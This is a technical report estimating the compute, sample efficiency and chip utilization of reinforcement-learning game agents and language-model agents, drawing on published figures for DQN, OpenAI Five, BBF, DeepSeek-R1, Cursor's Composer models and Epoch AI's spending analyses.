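An agent is sample-efficient if it needs little experience to reach a given level of skill, and compute-efficient if it needs little computation to do so. Developers often make agents more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient by doing more computation on each timestep of play.

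### Compute per timestep

Leaving out the game program, the compute for one timestep is approximately:

FLOP per forward pass × (passes to choose the action + 3 × times the learner uses the timestep)

An update again counts as three passes. For three of the systems discussed so far, this gives:

| System | FLOP per forward pass | Passes to choose an action | Uses in learning | FLOP per timestep or move |
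|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (Atari) | 5 × 10^6 | 1 | 8 | 1.3 × 10^8 |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | 1.6 × 10^9 | 1 | 1 | 6.3 × 10^9 |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3.3 × 10^10 | 1,600 | 1 | 5.3 × 10^13 |

The DQN row assumes the small network that OpenAI counted. DQN made one update, on a batch of 32 timesteps, for every four timesteps it played, so it used each timestep eight times on average. The OpenAI Five row covers the five copies of its larger network.

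A timestep took 50 times as much computation in OpenAI Five as in DQN because OpenAI Five's network was much larger. A move in AlphaGo Zero took about 8,500 times as much as a timestep in OpenAI Five, mostly because of the search. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of experience contained about 1,800 times as many timesteps as AlphaGo Zero's games had moves, but by these figures AlphaGo Zero still used almost five times as much compute. The earlier comparison, which allowed for changes in OpenAI Five's network and batch size during the run, gave a factor of three to four.

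### The same Atari games with 500 times less play

Go and Dota 2 differ in too many ways to show the effect of a change of method alone. Atari is a better test because researchers have used many methods to train agents on the same games and have reported the same kind of score.

The best-known version of DQN trained on 200 million frames per game. It acted on every fourth frame, so this is 50 million timesteps, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, put at about 925 hours of play. The Atari 100k benchmark, a set of 26 games, allows only 100,000 timesteps per game. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) converts this to 1.85 hours, a 500th of DQN's budget. Results on the benchmark use a human-normalized score:

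(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

An agent that presses buttons at random scores 0. A score of 1 matches a human tester who had about two hours to practise.

Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the tester on this budget in both mean and median score. It learns a model of the game from its own play and uses that model to search for good moves, with 50 simulations per search. It also repeats the search from stored timesteps with its current network, to get up-to-date learning targets from old play. In 120,000 updates with batches of 256, it repeated the search for 99% of the timesteps. At one search per timestep, this comes to about 1.5 billion simulations, compared with 5 million to choose the moves it played.

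*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron et al., 2023) reached a similar score without search. Its agent, BBF, is a descendant of DQN with a much larger network and a replay ratio (updates per timestep of play) of 8, compared with DQN's 0.25. Updating so often on so little data tends to make a network overfit its early experience, so BBF partly resets itself every 40,000 updates. It replaces the weights in its final layers with random ones and moves those in its earlier layers halfway towards random values.

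Replay ratios are comparable only for equal batch sizes. EfficientZero's is just 1.2, but its batches are eight times as large as BBF's, so both agents use each timestep hundreds of times:

| Agent | Hours of play | Replay ratio | Uses of each timestep | GPU-hours per game | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 925 | 0.25 | 8 | – | 2.20 | 0.96 | – |
| EfficientZero | 1.85 | 1.2 | 307 | 28–34 | 1.95 | 1.12 | 1.020 |
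| BBF | 1.85 | 8 | 256 | 5 | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.045 |

The interquartile mean (IQM) averages the middle half of all runs, so a few very high scores don't dominate it. Schwarzer and colleagues list the EfficientZero and BBF scores used here; Ye and colleagues report a slightly lower median for EfficientZero, 1.09. The difference in IQM is too small to rank the two agents, especially since EfficientZero's scores come from three runs per game and BBF's from 50.

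The GPU-hour figures exclude CPU use, and EfficientZero needed about 512 CPU cores while BBF needed one. Ye and colleagues report 7 hours on four GPUs, and Schwarzer and colleagues report 8.5 hours.

BBF roughly matched DQN's skill with 500 times less play, but it used more computation. At 1.25 × 10^8 FLOP per timestep, DQN's 50 million timesteps come to 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP. BBF trained for 10 hours on half of an A100, a chip with a 16-bit peak rate of 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If utilization was 10%, those five GPU-hours come to 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP. From DQN to BBF:

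- experience fell by a factor of 500
- compute per timestep rose by a factor of about 45,000
- total compute rose by a factor of about 90

These figures are rough. DQN's 200-million-frame version had a larger network than the one OpenAI counted. It used about four times as much arithmetic per pass, which would reduce the last factor to a little over 20. Schwarzer and colleagues also describe the match with DQN in two ways. One passage refers to 500 times more data, and another refers to 256 hours of play, which would be about 140 times more. Either way, the agent that played much less still used more arithmetic.

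### Trading updates for play

BBF also shows that a single method can trade experience for computation. On a wider set of 55 Atari games, BBF with a replay ratio of 8 took 100,000 timesteps, or 800,000 updates, to roughly match DQN's final score. With a replay ratio of 2, it reached that score in fewer than 200,000 timesteps, or 400,000 updates. The second run used up to twice as much play but less than half as many updates, which account for most of the computation. A team training on a physical robot would prefer the higher replay ratio, while a team with a fast simulator would prefer the lower one.

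Extra computation doesn't always make up for missing experience. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tried two ways of spending more on the same two hours of play, both at a replay ratio of 2:

| Agent | Parameters | GPU-hours relative to BBF | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 1 | 0.84 |
| BBF with wider layers | 210 million | 14.03 | 0.72 |
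| MeanQ-BBF, five networks | 195 million | 8.11 | 0.96 |

The wider network did worse than the original, probably because it overfitted. MeanQ-BBF averages the estimates of five BBF networks to reduce noise. Each network's learning targets depend on the estimates of all five, so computing the targets takes 25 forward passes per step instead of one.

Raising the replay ratio seems to improve BBF with less extra computation than MeanQ-BBF requires. Going from 2 to 8 takes four times as many updates and raises the IQM by about 0.2, based on a comparison of the two papers' results. MeanQ-BBF gains 0.12 for eight times the GPU time. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect their method to improve at higher replay ratios too, but they lacked the computing resources to test this.

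A better method can also reduce computation without requiring more play. IRIS, an agent that learns inside its own model of each game, used half of an A100 for a week, or 84 GPU-hours, to reach an IQM of 0.50. BBF reached twice that score in a seventeenth of the GPU time.

Recent progress on the benchmark has been uneven. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 1.57 and a median of 0.71, better than the other model-based agents it lists but below EfficientZero and BBF. MeanQ-BBF scores 0.96, also below BBF's published 1.045.

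*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, names BBF as the leader, while the 2025 paper on masked latent transformers names EfficientZero V2. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improves on the original EfficientZero by relying less on the rewards an older policy collected. Its agent estimates the value of a stored position by averaging the results of a new search with the current network. This is another way to learn more from old play by doing more computation on it.

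### Why OpenAI Five needed fresh play

OpenAI Five could not reuse its experience this way. Its developers trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which works best on games played by the current policy. PPO estimates how good an action was from the reward that followed, which depends on how the agent played afterwards. Once the policy has changed, the rewards in an old recording reflect how the agent used to play.

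DQN instead learns the value of each possible action in a situation. It calculates this value from the immediate reward and its current estimate of the best next action's value, so a stored timestep remains useful after the policy changes.

Berner and colleagues measured how much stale data slows learning in short, small-batch runs like those in their batch-size experiment. They defined staleness as the number of parameter versions between the network that played and the network that is learning, with a new version every 32 gradient steps. They increased staleness by holding data in a queue before it reached the learner. Staleness of about eight versions, the delay of a few minutes mentioned earlier, was enough to slow learning markedly.

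The problem was worse early in the project, when they had machines send data only after playing a complete game. The data could be several hours old by the time it was sent, and the resulting gradients were "often useless or destructive". The final system kept staleness between zero and one version.

Berner and colleagues tested sample reuse by cutting the number of machines playing games to a half, a quarter and an eighth while leaving the learner unchanged. Using each sample two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning. With an eighth of the machines, the learner used each sample about 6.3 times, and the agent levelled off below a TrueSkill rating of 75, compared with about 105 for a simple program with hand-written rules.

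This is a much worse tradeoff than BBF's. If a learner uses each timestep twice but needs twice as many updates, it needs the same amount of play and twice the optimization compute. If it uses each timestep three times and still needs twice as many updates, it needs a third less play but still twice the optimization compute.

Berner and colleagues also tried doubling the number of machines playing games, which reduced the average to 0.57 uses per sample. Learning improved slightly, although the learner never used some of the data. The learner draws samples at random, so even at an average of one use per sample, it uses some twice and others never.

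The evidence for these effects comes only from early training, and most settings had only one run. The reuse test used fewer machines and so had fewer games in progress, which reduced the variety of the data as well as its quantity. But the effects were large compared with the variation of about two TrueSkill points between identical runs.

If a training method uses each timestep once and the network stays the same, twice as many years of play take twice as many operations. Years can then be a fair guide to relative compute within one run. But OpenAI Five's network grew from 43.5 million parameters to 158.5 million in its final version, so a year of play late in the run took about 3.6 times as much computation as a year at the start.

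### Thousands of years against a human career

OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of simulated Dota 2, about 79,000 times as long as a person with 5,000 hours of practice, which is about 0.57 years of play without a break. Someone who had played continuously from the game's release in 2013 until the 2019 match would have had only about six years. Ye and colleagues make a similar comparison for AlphaZero, whose 21 million training games would take a professional 11,500 years at five games a day.

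These comparisons are good evidence that the agents learn little from each game. Berner and colleagues also say that the agents' need for fresh data "underlines how sample inefficient they are". *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on current training methods, makes the much-repeated claim that language models are a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training, but it shows no calculation.

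However, people don't start from random weights. A new Dota 2 player already knows what a map is, can read an item's description and expects a badly injured character to retreat. Players also learn from one another. Berner and colleagues report that the game averaged between 500,000 and 1,000,000 simultaneous players from 2013 to 2019, so the community gained at least 500,000 player-years of experience each year. OpenAI Five's training contained about 450,000 player-years in total, counting all ten heroes. A count of professionals' own practice hours leaves out what they can learn from the community through guides, matches and teammates.

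Some agents also learn from human play. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar's network to imitate recorded human games, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Berner and colleagues note that during this later training, AlphaStar also used statistics from human replays for decisions such as what to build and in what order. The 200 years of StarCraft II reported for each agent in the 14-day league don't include the recorded human games. OpenAI Five didn't learn from human games, but its developers wrote rules for buying items and designed its rewards from their knowledge of Dota 2. The difference between AlphaStar's 200 years and OpenAI Five's 45,000 is therefore weak evidence of which agent learned faster.

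The totals are also large because the feedback is so narrow. A person who loses a game can often see why, while an agent may receive only a number. An agent trained with OpenAI Five's method, but rewarded only on whether it won or lost, reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, though Berner and colleagues say that the method's other rewards were important for successful training.

EfficientZero gives stronger evidence, because it also learns to predict its network's internal description of the next screen, a set of at least several hundred numbers. Without this extra task, its mean score fell from 1.94 to 0.88. Part of the inefficiency therefore comes from learning methods that don't use most of what the agent sees.

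BBF's IQM on the Atari games was slightly higher than the human tester's after a similar amount of practice, but the tester was close to a beginner. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that even agents with far higher average scores remain well behind human world records. BBF's results also varied widely between games. It beat the tester in only 12 of the 26, scoring 371 against 31 in Breakout but 1,233 against 42,055 in Seaquest.

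Developers may have little reason to limit the experience an agent uses when a simulator can produce more at low cost. Berner and colleagues describe adding machines to play more games as a relatively cheap way to speed up training, so the 45,000 years of experience partly reflect that low cost.

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) objects to training some agents on 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of play, which was longer than Atari games had existed. It recommends improving learning within 200 million frames instead, because methods that need ever more data are hard to use outside simulators. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) also finds that all the most impressive results in games depended on large numbers of simulated games.

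A trained network can also be copied, whereas each person has to learn the game separately. OpenAI Five played 7,257 public games in four days without relearning Dota 2 for each opponent. If a million copies were in use, its 45,000 years of training would come to about 16 days per copy. The essay on learning on the job describes the same argument for language models, whose developers can spread the cost of training over billions of user sessions.

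Copying an agent reduces the experience needed per user, but the first copy still needs all of it. The essay argues that for skills such as running a business or winning court cases, no amount of computing can supply that experience in the usual way, because results take months or years to appear and nobody can replay the same situation thousands of times.

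## Compute figures for language-model agents

A compute estimate for a language-model agent has to cover several stages of training. The first is pretraining, for which the rule of 6N FLOP per token works well. Many developers then add supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example solutions and takes the same compute per token. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model generates its own training data in this stage, so the estimate has to include the compute used to generate it, as the estimate for AlphaGo Zero did.

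### Counting the operations

For a model with N active parameters, writing a token takes about 2N FLOP and learning from it about 6N. With attention included, the estimate for reinforcement learning is:

RL compute ≈ (2N + A) × tokens in the rollouts + 3 × (2N + A) × tokens trained on

A is the attention computation for one token in a forward pass. Attention is the part of a transformer that compares each token with the earlier ones, so its cost grows with the length of the text. For a standard transformer:

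A ≈ 4 × layers × width × average number of earlier tokens

The width is how many numbers represent a token inside each layer. For each earlier token, a layer does one multiply-add per number to compare it with the current token and another to bring in its content, for a total of four FLOP per number. A is small enough to ignore in pretraining on short passages, but an agent's rollout can run to 100,000 tokens.

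The tokens in a rollout include the task description and everything the tools return. The model doesn't write these tokens, but reading a token takes as many operations as writing one. If the learner uses every token once, the total is 8N + 4A operations per token.

Real systems often do more computation than this. *DORA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a stage between generation and training that computes rewards and the outputs of a reference model, which can add another forward pass per token. Some systems discard the longest rollouts before they finish, so the model generates tokens it never learns from. Others switch to new weights partway through a rollout, and the model then has to process the whole text again because its stored intermediate results came from the old weights. Several attempts at a task often begin with identical instructions, which the chips may process again for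 every attempt (NVIDIA, 2026).

### A small search agent

*Glasseek* (2026) describes a training run small enough to work through. Its developers trained a search agent with 9 billion parameters for 100 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task, or 12,800 rollouts in all. Suppose that the rollouts averaged 40,000 tokens and that the model was a standard transformer with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The average token then had 20,000 tokens before it:

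- tokens: 12,800 × 40,000 ≈ 5.1 × 10^8
- forward pass without attention: 2 × 9 × 10^9 = 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP per token
- attention: 4 × 32 × 4,096 × 20,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^10 FLOP per token
- total: 4 × 2.85 × 10^10 × 5.1 × 10^8 ≈ 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP

This is about two thirds of a petaflop/s-day. Attention adds 58% to the compute calculated from the parameters alone, although some recent models use forms of attention that need less compute.

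The reinforcement learning took about 48 hours on 32 GPUs, or 1,536 GPU-hours. If the GPUs were H100s, they could have performed 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP at their 16-bit peak rate, so utilization would have been about 1%. This figure depends heavily on the assumed rollout length. If every rollout had filled 131,072 tokens, the limit in the earlier supervised stage, the total would be 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP and utilization about 6%. On A100s, which have about a third of the peak rate, utilization would be about 3% and 20%, respectively.

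An analyst who assumed H100s and 30% utilization, a typical value for pretraining, would estimate 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 28 times the operation count.

### Why a chip-hour of reinforcement learning yields less

A model generates its rollout one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the weights from memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 9-billion-parameter model take up 18 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading them once takes about 5.4 milliseconds. The forward pass for one token uses only 0.3% of the operations the chip could perform in that time.

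A chip can read the weights once and use them for many rollouts at the same time. With 100 rollouts, utilization could in principle reach 34%. But the chip must also read each rollout's cache, a stored record of its text so far. The caches of long rollouts fill the memory, so fewer rollouts fit on a chip. The Glasseek run had 128 rollouts per step for 32 GPUs, or four per GPU, which would allow a utilization of about 1.4% during generation, close to the first estimate above.

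A language model processes input much faster than it generates text, because the chip can process thousands of input tokens at once. A tool result of 10,000 tokens adds as many operations as 10,000 generated tokens, but takes far less time to process.

Chips sometimes sit idle during training. Google, introducing its training library Tunix, describes TPUs that wait while an agent runs code, queries a database or searches the web. Rollouts also differ in length. In the workloads that Hu and colleagues studied, the 99th-percentile response was more than ten times as long as the median. In synchronous training, an update has to wait for the whole batch, so most chips sit idle while the last few rollouts finish. *Seer* (2025) reports that this last phase can take nearly half of the rollout time.

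Adding chips doesn't raise training speed much. *Part II* (2025), which presents a training system called ROLL Flash, makes this point in general terms, and Hu and colleagues measured the effect. With a 32-billion-parameter model, their synchronous system processed about 14,100 tokens per second on 64 H800 GPUs and 16,100 on 128, so doubling the chips raised the speed by only 14%. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, utilization was about 6% on 64 GPUs and 3% on 128, or slightly more with attention included.

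These values are at the low end of what analysts assume. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but its appendix gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning. At the geometric midpoints, a chip-hour of reinforcement learning yields a little under half as many operations as one of pretraining using the 5–20% range, and about a seventh as many using the 1–10% range.

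Number formats further complicate the conversion. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its own coding agents. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's expert layers use 4-bit numbers in the forward pass and 8-bit numbers in the backward pass, so no single peak rate applies to the whole run.

### Asynchronous training

Developers can keep the chips busier by running generation and training at the same time, as OpenAI did for OpenAI Five. The learner starts an update once enough rollouts have arrived, and slower rollouts go into a later batch. DORA keeps several versions of the weights in use so that each rollout uses the same version from start to finish. Cursor's system can instead switch a rollout to new weights partway through, so that its later tokens come from a more recent version.

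Hu and colleagues compared DORA with synchronous training on the same hardware. The table adds utilization, again at 8N FLOP per token:

| H800 GPUs | Tokens per second, synchronous | Tokens per second, DORA | Gain | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 14,100 | 23,300 | 1.65× | 6% to 9% |
| 128 | 16,100 | 34,100 | 2.12× | 3% to 7% |

Asynchronous training saves chip-hours but not operations, and even with DORA, utilization stayed well below typical values for pretraining.

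The gains can be larger at scale. Meituan, the Chinese technology company that developed DORA, used it to train a model of about 500 billion parameters. On 4,096 chips, rollouts ran 3.6 times as fast as in Meituan's synchronous system for mathematics and reasoning with tools, and up to 6.2 times as fast for agent tasks, where rollout lengths vary most. Training as a whole ran two to four times as fast. Meituan was measuring its own system, although Hu and colleagues describe the synchronous baseline as well tuned.

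The disadvantage is stale data, as it was for OpenAI Five. When Hu and colleagues allowed more versions of the weights in use at once, the model learned somewhat more slowly, so it may need extra updates that use up part of the saving. *Seer* notes that many practitioners prefer synchronous training because it is more stable. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) still described most large-scale reinforcement learning on language models as synchronous.

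Newer methods tolerate more delay. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports stable training of a 30-billion-parameter model over 1,450 updates with a lag of eight versions. Its method uses one rollout per task, whereas common methods compare a group of attempts at the same task and must wait for all of them to finish. On a smaller mathematics model, the method averaged 38.0 across five benchmarks, compared with 36.3 for published synchronous methods, and used half as many rollouts. If the rollouts were equally long, this also halved the generation compute.

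### Tests and websites set the pace

OpenAI could choose how fast Dota 2 ran, but language-model agents have to wait for software tests to finish and websites to respond. The speed factor is therefore close to one, and nearly all additional experience has to come from running copies in parallel.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, runs each attempt in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. One unit of the platform has nearly 160 machines with 30,000 CPU cores in total. On a typical day it serves about 3 million sandboxes, with up to 380,000 open at once. A single job may request 32,000 sandboxes. The median sandbox lasts about 16 to 17 minutes, depending on its type, and the longest 1% last more than three hours.

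At 16 minutes each, 3 million sandboxes add up to about 90 years of sandbox time per day, a little over a third of OpenAI Five's 250 years of play. The long sandboxes would raise the total, but the total covers tests of finished models as well as training. Sandboxes also spend much of their time idle while the model writes, so about 90% of them use no more than 5% of the CPU capacity they request. A sandbox-year therefore contains much less activity than a year of Dota 2.

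With the same lifetimes, a synchronous batch could spend hours waiting for its slowest sandboxes. In a job with 32,000 sandboxes, half would finish within about 17 minutes, but 320 would still be running after three hours.

Running the environments also takes machine time. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this time alone by running fixed sequences of 150 actions without a model. The fastest of four set-ups took 23.4 seconds per sequence and the slowest 42.5. At those rates, a million rollouts would take about 6,500 worker-hours on the fastest set-up and 11,800 on the slowest. Graviet and colleagues work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, and hosted sandboxes started fastest in their tests, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

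Even the slowest set-up took less than 0.3 seconds per action. Given DeepSeek's median of over 15 minutes, this suggests that text generation takes most of the time on ordinary coding tasks, unless DeepSeek's tasks have much slower tests.

For agents that search the web, chip-hours depend partly on how quickly the search service responds. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which presents a research agent, therefore also reports the numbers of updates and rollouts, which don't depend on the service or the chips. The agent's reinforcement learning took 750 GPU-hours on eight A100s, about a thirteenth of what an earlier agent, DR Tulu, needed. It used 13.6 times fewer updates but only 6.8 times fewer rollouts. If the two agents' rollouts were equally long, the number of operations fell by a factor of about 7, roughly half the factor for GPU-hours.

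Coding environments are also easy to copy. Cursor's platform runs hundreds of thousands of them per cluster. It can save a snapshot of an environment, including its memory, and start new copies from it, so a long rollout can resume after a failure. A live website may change between attempts or limit the number of requests, and a negotiation with a real customer happens only once. In such cases, developers have to build a substitute, as Cursor did by running a separate copy of its own servers for training, or collect experience only as fast as real interactions occur.

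### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek has published some of the clearest compute figures. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the base model, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers two reasoning models built on it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone and R1 with supervised fine-tuning as well.

| Stage | H800-hours |
|---|---|
| V3 pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 |
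| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 |
| R1-Zero: 512 GPUs for about 198 hours | 101,000 |
| R1: 512 GPUs for about 80 hours | 41,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 |

V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, with the chips running at 35% of their 16-bit peak rate. The two reasoning runs together took 142,000 GPU-hours, or between 2.5 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP if utilization was 5–20%. They therefore took 5% as many chip-hours as pretraining but only about 1–3% as many operations.

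Other reasoning models of that time were on a similar scale. The reasoning stage typically took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, according to The Decoder's report on an Epoch AI analysis. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 140,000 H100-hours, or roughly 10^23 FLOP, which implies a utilization of 20%. Some of these figures include supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, so not all of them measure reinforcement learning alone.

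Cursor reports a very different balance, though in ratios rather than totals. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company says that it scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold and that post-training used more compute than had been used to pretrain the base model. Post-training may include other stages, so reinforcement learning alone may not have used more compute than pretraining.

Composer 2 and its successor, Composer 2.5, start from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 32 billion active parameters. Cursor says 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into "additional training and RL". For Composer 2, the additional training included further pretraining on code. If the share refers to operations, Composer 2.5's later training used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for every 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP (one trillion tokens) of Moonshot's pretraining.

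If Cursor's 85% figure refers to chip-hours, the additional work's share of operations was probably smaller. If all of that work was reinforcement learning, 85% of the chip-hours would give about 71% of the operations under Epoch AI's first utilization range and only 44% under its second. Cursor didn't do the pretraining, so it may have estimated the remaining 15% from parameter and token counts, which would make it more likely that the figure refers to operations. In May 2026, Cursor said it was training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

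The same ambiguity affects Grok 4. *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (Palazzolo) reports xAI's statement that the model used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3 did. A second-hand summary, TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025), says that reinforcement learning and pretraining received equal compute. If "compute" here means operations, Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP implies 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for each stage, hundreds of times as much as the largest of the earlier reasoning stages used.

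If the equality between pretraining and reinforcement learning refers to chip-hours, each stage took half of the 246 million H100-hours that Epoch AI estimated. Reinforcement learning at 20% utilization would then have contributed about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. For the total to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, pretraining would have needed 93% utilization at 16 bits, which is not plausible. Either the equality refers to operations or at least one of the estimates is wrong, and neither estimate is firm enough to settle which.

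### How much a model learns from a rollout

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the computation it uses. In pretraining, the model sees the actual next token after each prediction. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

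In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. For a pass-or-fail task with a probability p of success, the result carries:

information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of one bit when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 90% it is 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08. Spread over the tokens in a rollout, the signal is very thin:

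| Training | Information per token |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 3 bits |
| Rollouts of 10,000 tokens | At most 0.0001 bits |
| Rollouts of 1 million tokens | At most 0.000001 bits |

The shorter length roughly matches DeepSeek-R1, which generated 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics contest. The longer length is Ord's guess for the hardest agent tasks of 2025. He puts the overall gap at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Including the compute used to generate the tokens changes this gap little, since it raises the total per token from 6N to 8N FLOP. Lower utilization widens the gap in chip-hours, but only by a further factor of two to seven.

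If the Glasseek run had used pass-or-fail rewards, its 12,800 rollouts would have provided at most 12,800 bits of reward information, or 1.6 kilobytes.

Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less from a token of text than the token contains. He adds that some information is more useful than other information, since whether a solution worked nearly always matters for the task and the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly does. He concedes that the argument could therefore carry "a lot less weight" than it first appears to.

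Developers can also provide more than one bit of information by giving credit for partial success, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of such a score. *DEEPRUBRIC* offers some evidence that better feedback helps, since it attributes its agent's smaller number of updates to more detailed scoring criteria. That agent and DR Tulu also differed in other ways, so the criteria may not explain the whole reduction. An agent could in principle also learn by predicting what its tools will return, much as EfficientZero learned by predicting the next screen.

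Another reply is that a pretrained model may need very little information. If it already solves a problem occasionally, a few bits could be enough to make it do so reliably. DeepSeek-R1 fits this account, since it became a reasoning model with a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining. But if this account is complete, reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites research that supports this view but reports a different result for Composer 2. During training, both the model's average score and its best score over several attempts rose. The rise in the best score suggests that the model also became able to solve new problems, though it might have solved some of them at the start of training if given more attempts.

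Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth. DeepMind's Atari and Go agents, for example, became superhuman at single games but couldn't transfer what they had learned to others. He hypothesizes that language models will gain less breadth from reinforcement learning than they did from pretraining. If he is right, 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning on code and 10^25 FLOP of pretraining would improve a model in different ways, even though they add the same amount to its total training compute. In a companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he also argues that extra compute is less effective during reinforcement learning than when the finished model is generating answers.

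With a pass-or-fail reward, longer tasks give an agent less information to learn from per unit of compute and per unit of time. If a project takes a month, each copy of the agent gets at most one bit per month. Running a thousand copies could provide up to a thousand bits in the same month, but would use a thousand times as much compute.

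## Where a training run begins and ends

Most of the totals so far cover only the final training run, which produced the published model, and exclude the experiments that preceded it. For AlexNet, the boundary is easy to find because training began from random weights, went through the same pictures 90 times and stopped. For later systems, an analyst has to decide whether to count failed attempts, training done before the environment changed, or another company's work on the weights or the data.

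In its March 2026 study of research spending, Epoch AI defines a model's final training run as the training of that model, including pretraining and post-training. If a developer releases a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, the study counts the base model's compute only once.

### Failed and exploratory runs

Before a final run, developers test ideas at several scales, generate synthetic data (training text written by a model) and train models they never release. Epoch AI compared the cost of final runs with everything three companies spent on compute for research and development. The last column here multiplies the two before it:

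| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, but not the cost of their final runs. Epoch AI estimated that cost by taking the models' training compute, mostly from its own database, converting it to chip-hours with the hardware formula and multiplying by an hourly price.

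Epoch AI assumed H800 chips with a peak rate of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour and, for pretraining, a utilization of 15–35%. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, 10^24 FLOP takes 1.2 million chip-hours and costs $2.6 million. At the extremes, it costs $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Epoch AI repeated the calculation with 50,000 random draws from the ranges. Each draw used the same price for every model, so errors in the price don't average out across a company's models.

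Companies spend money on a model before they release it, so Epoch AI matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. Assuming a different delay could move a large model into or out of the comparison.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Epoch AI puts its training cost at $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. The 12% figure is a lower bound, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its research costs in the total.

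The shares measure spending, and research tends to use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle between experiments. If final runs took 10% of the spending and had twice the utilization of everything else, they would account for 18% of the operations. Z.ai's true share may be lower, because its disclosed total covers fees paid to outside suppliers and leaves out research on its own hardware.

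Multiplying a model's training compute by ten to account for failed attempts would also be wrong, because much of the other 77–90% of the spending probably has little to do with that model. It includes basic research and work on models that were released later or not at all.

Epoch AI expected companies behind the leaders to devote a larger share of their spending to final runs, since they can skip experiments whose results others have already found. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share appears similar to OpenAI's. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't confirm or refute the prediction. They do support the narrower finding that final runs took a minority of the spending at each company. Epoch AI notes that posts in the newsletter where the study appeared express their authors' views, not necessarily the organisation's.

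### One agent through many changes

OpenAI Five kept a single set of weights for almost ten months while the game and the network changed. Berner and colleagues give three reasons for the changes. They revised the rewards, observations and network as they learned what worked. They gradually let the agent use more of the game's items and actions. Valve, which makes Dota 2, also released new versions, which the agent had to play to face human opponents.

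After such a change, developers usually restart training from random weights. Here the changes came about every two weeks, and restarting each time would have been too slow and expensive, so the developers used a set of methods they call surgery to fit the old weights into a new network without losing skill.

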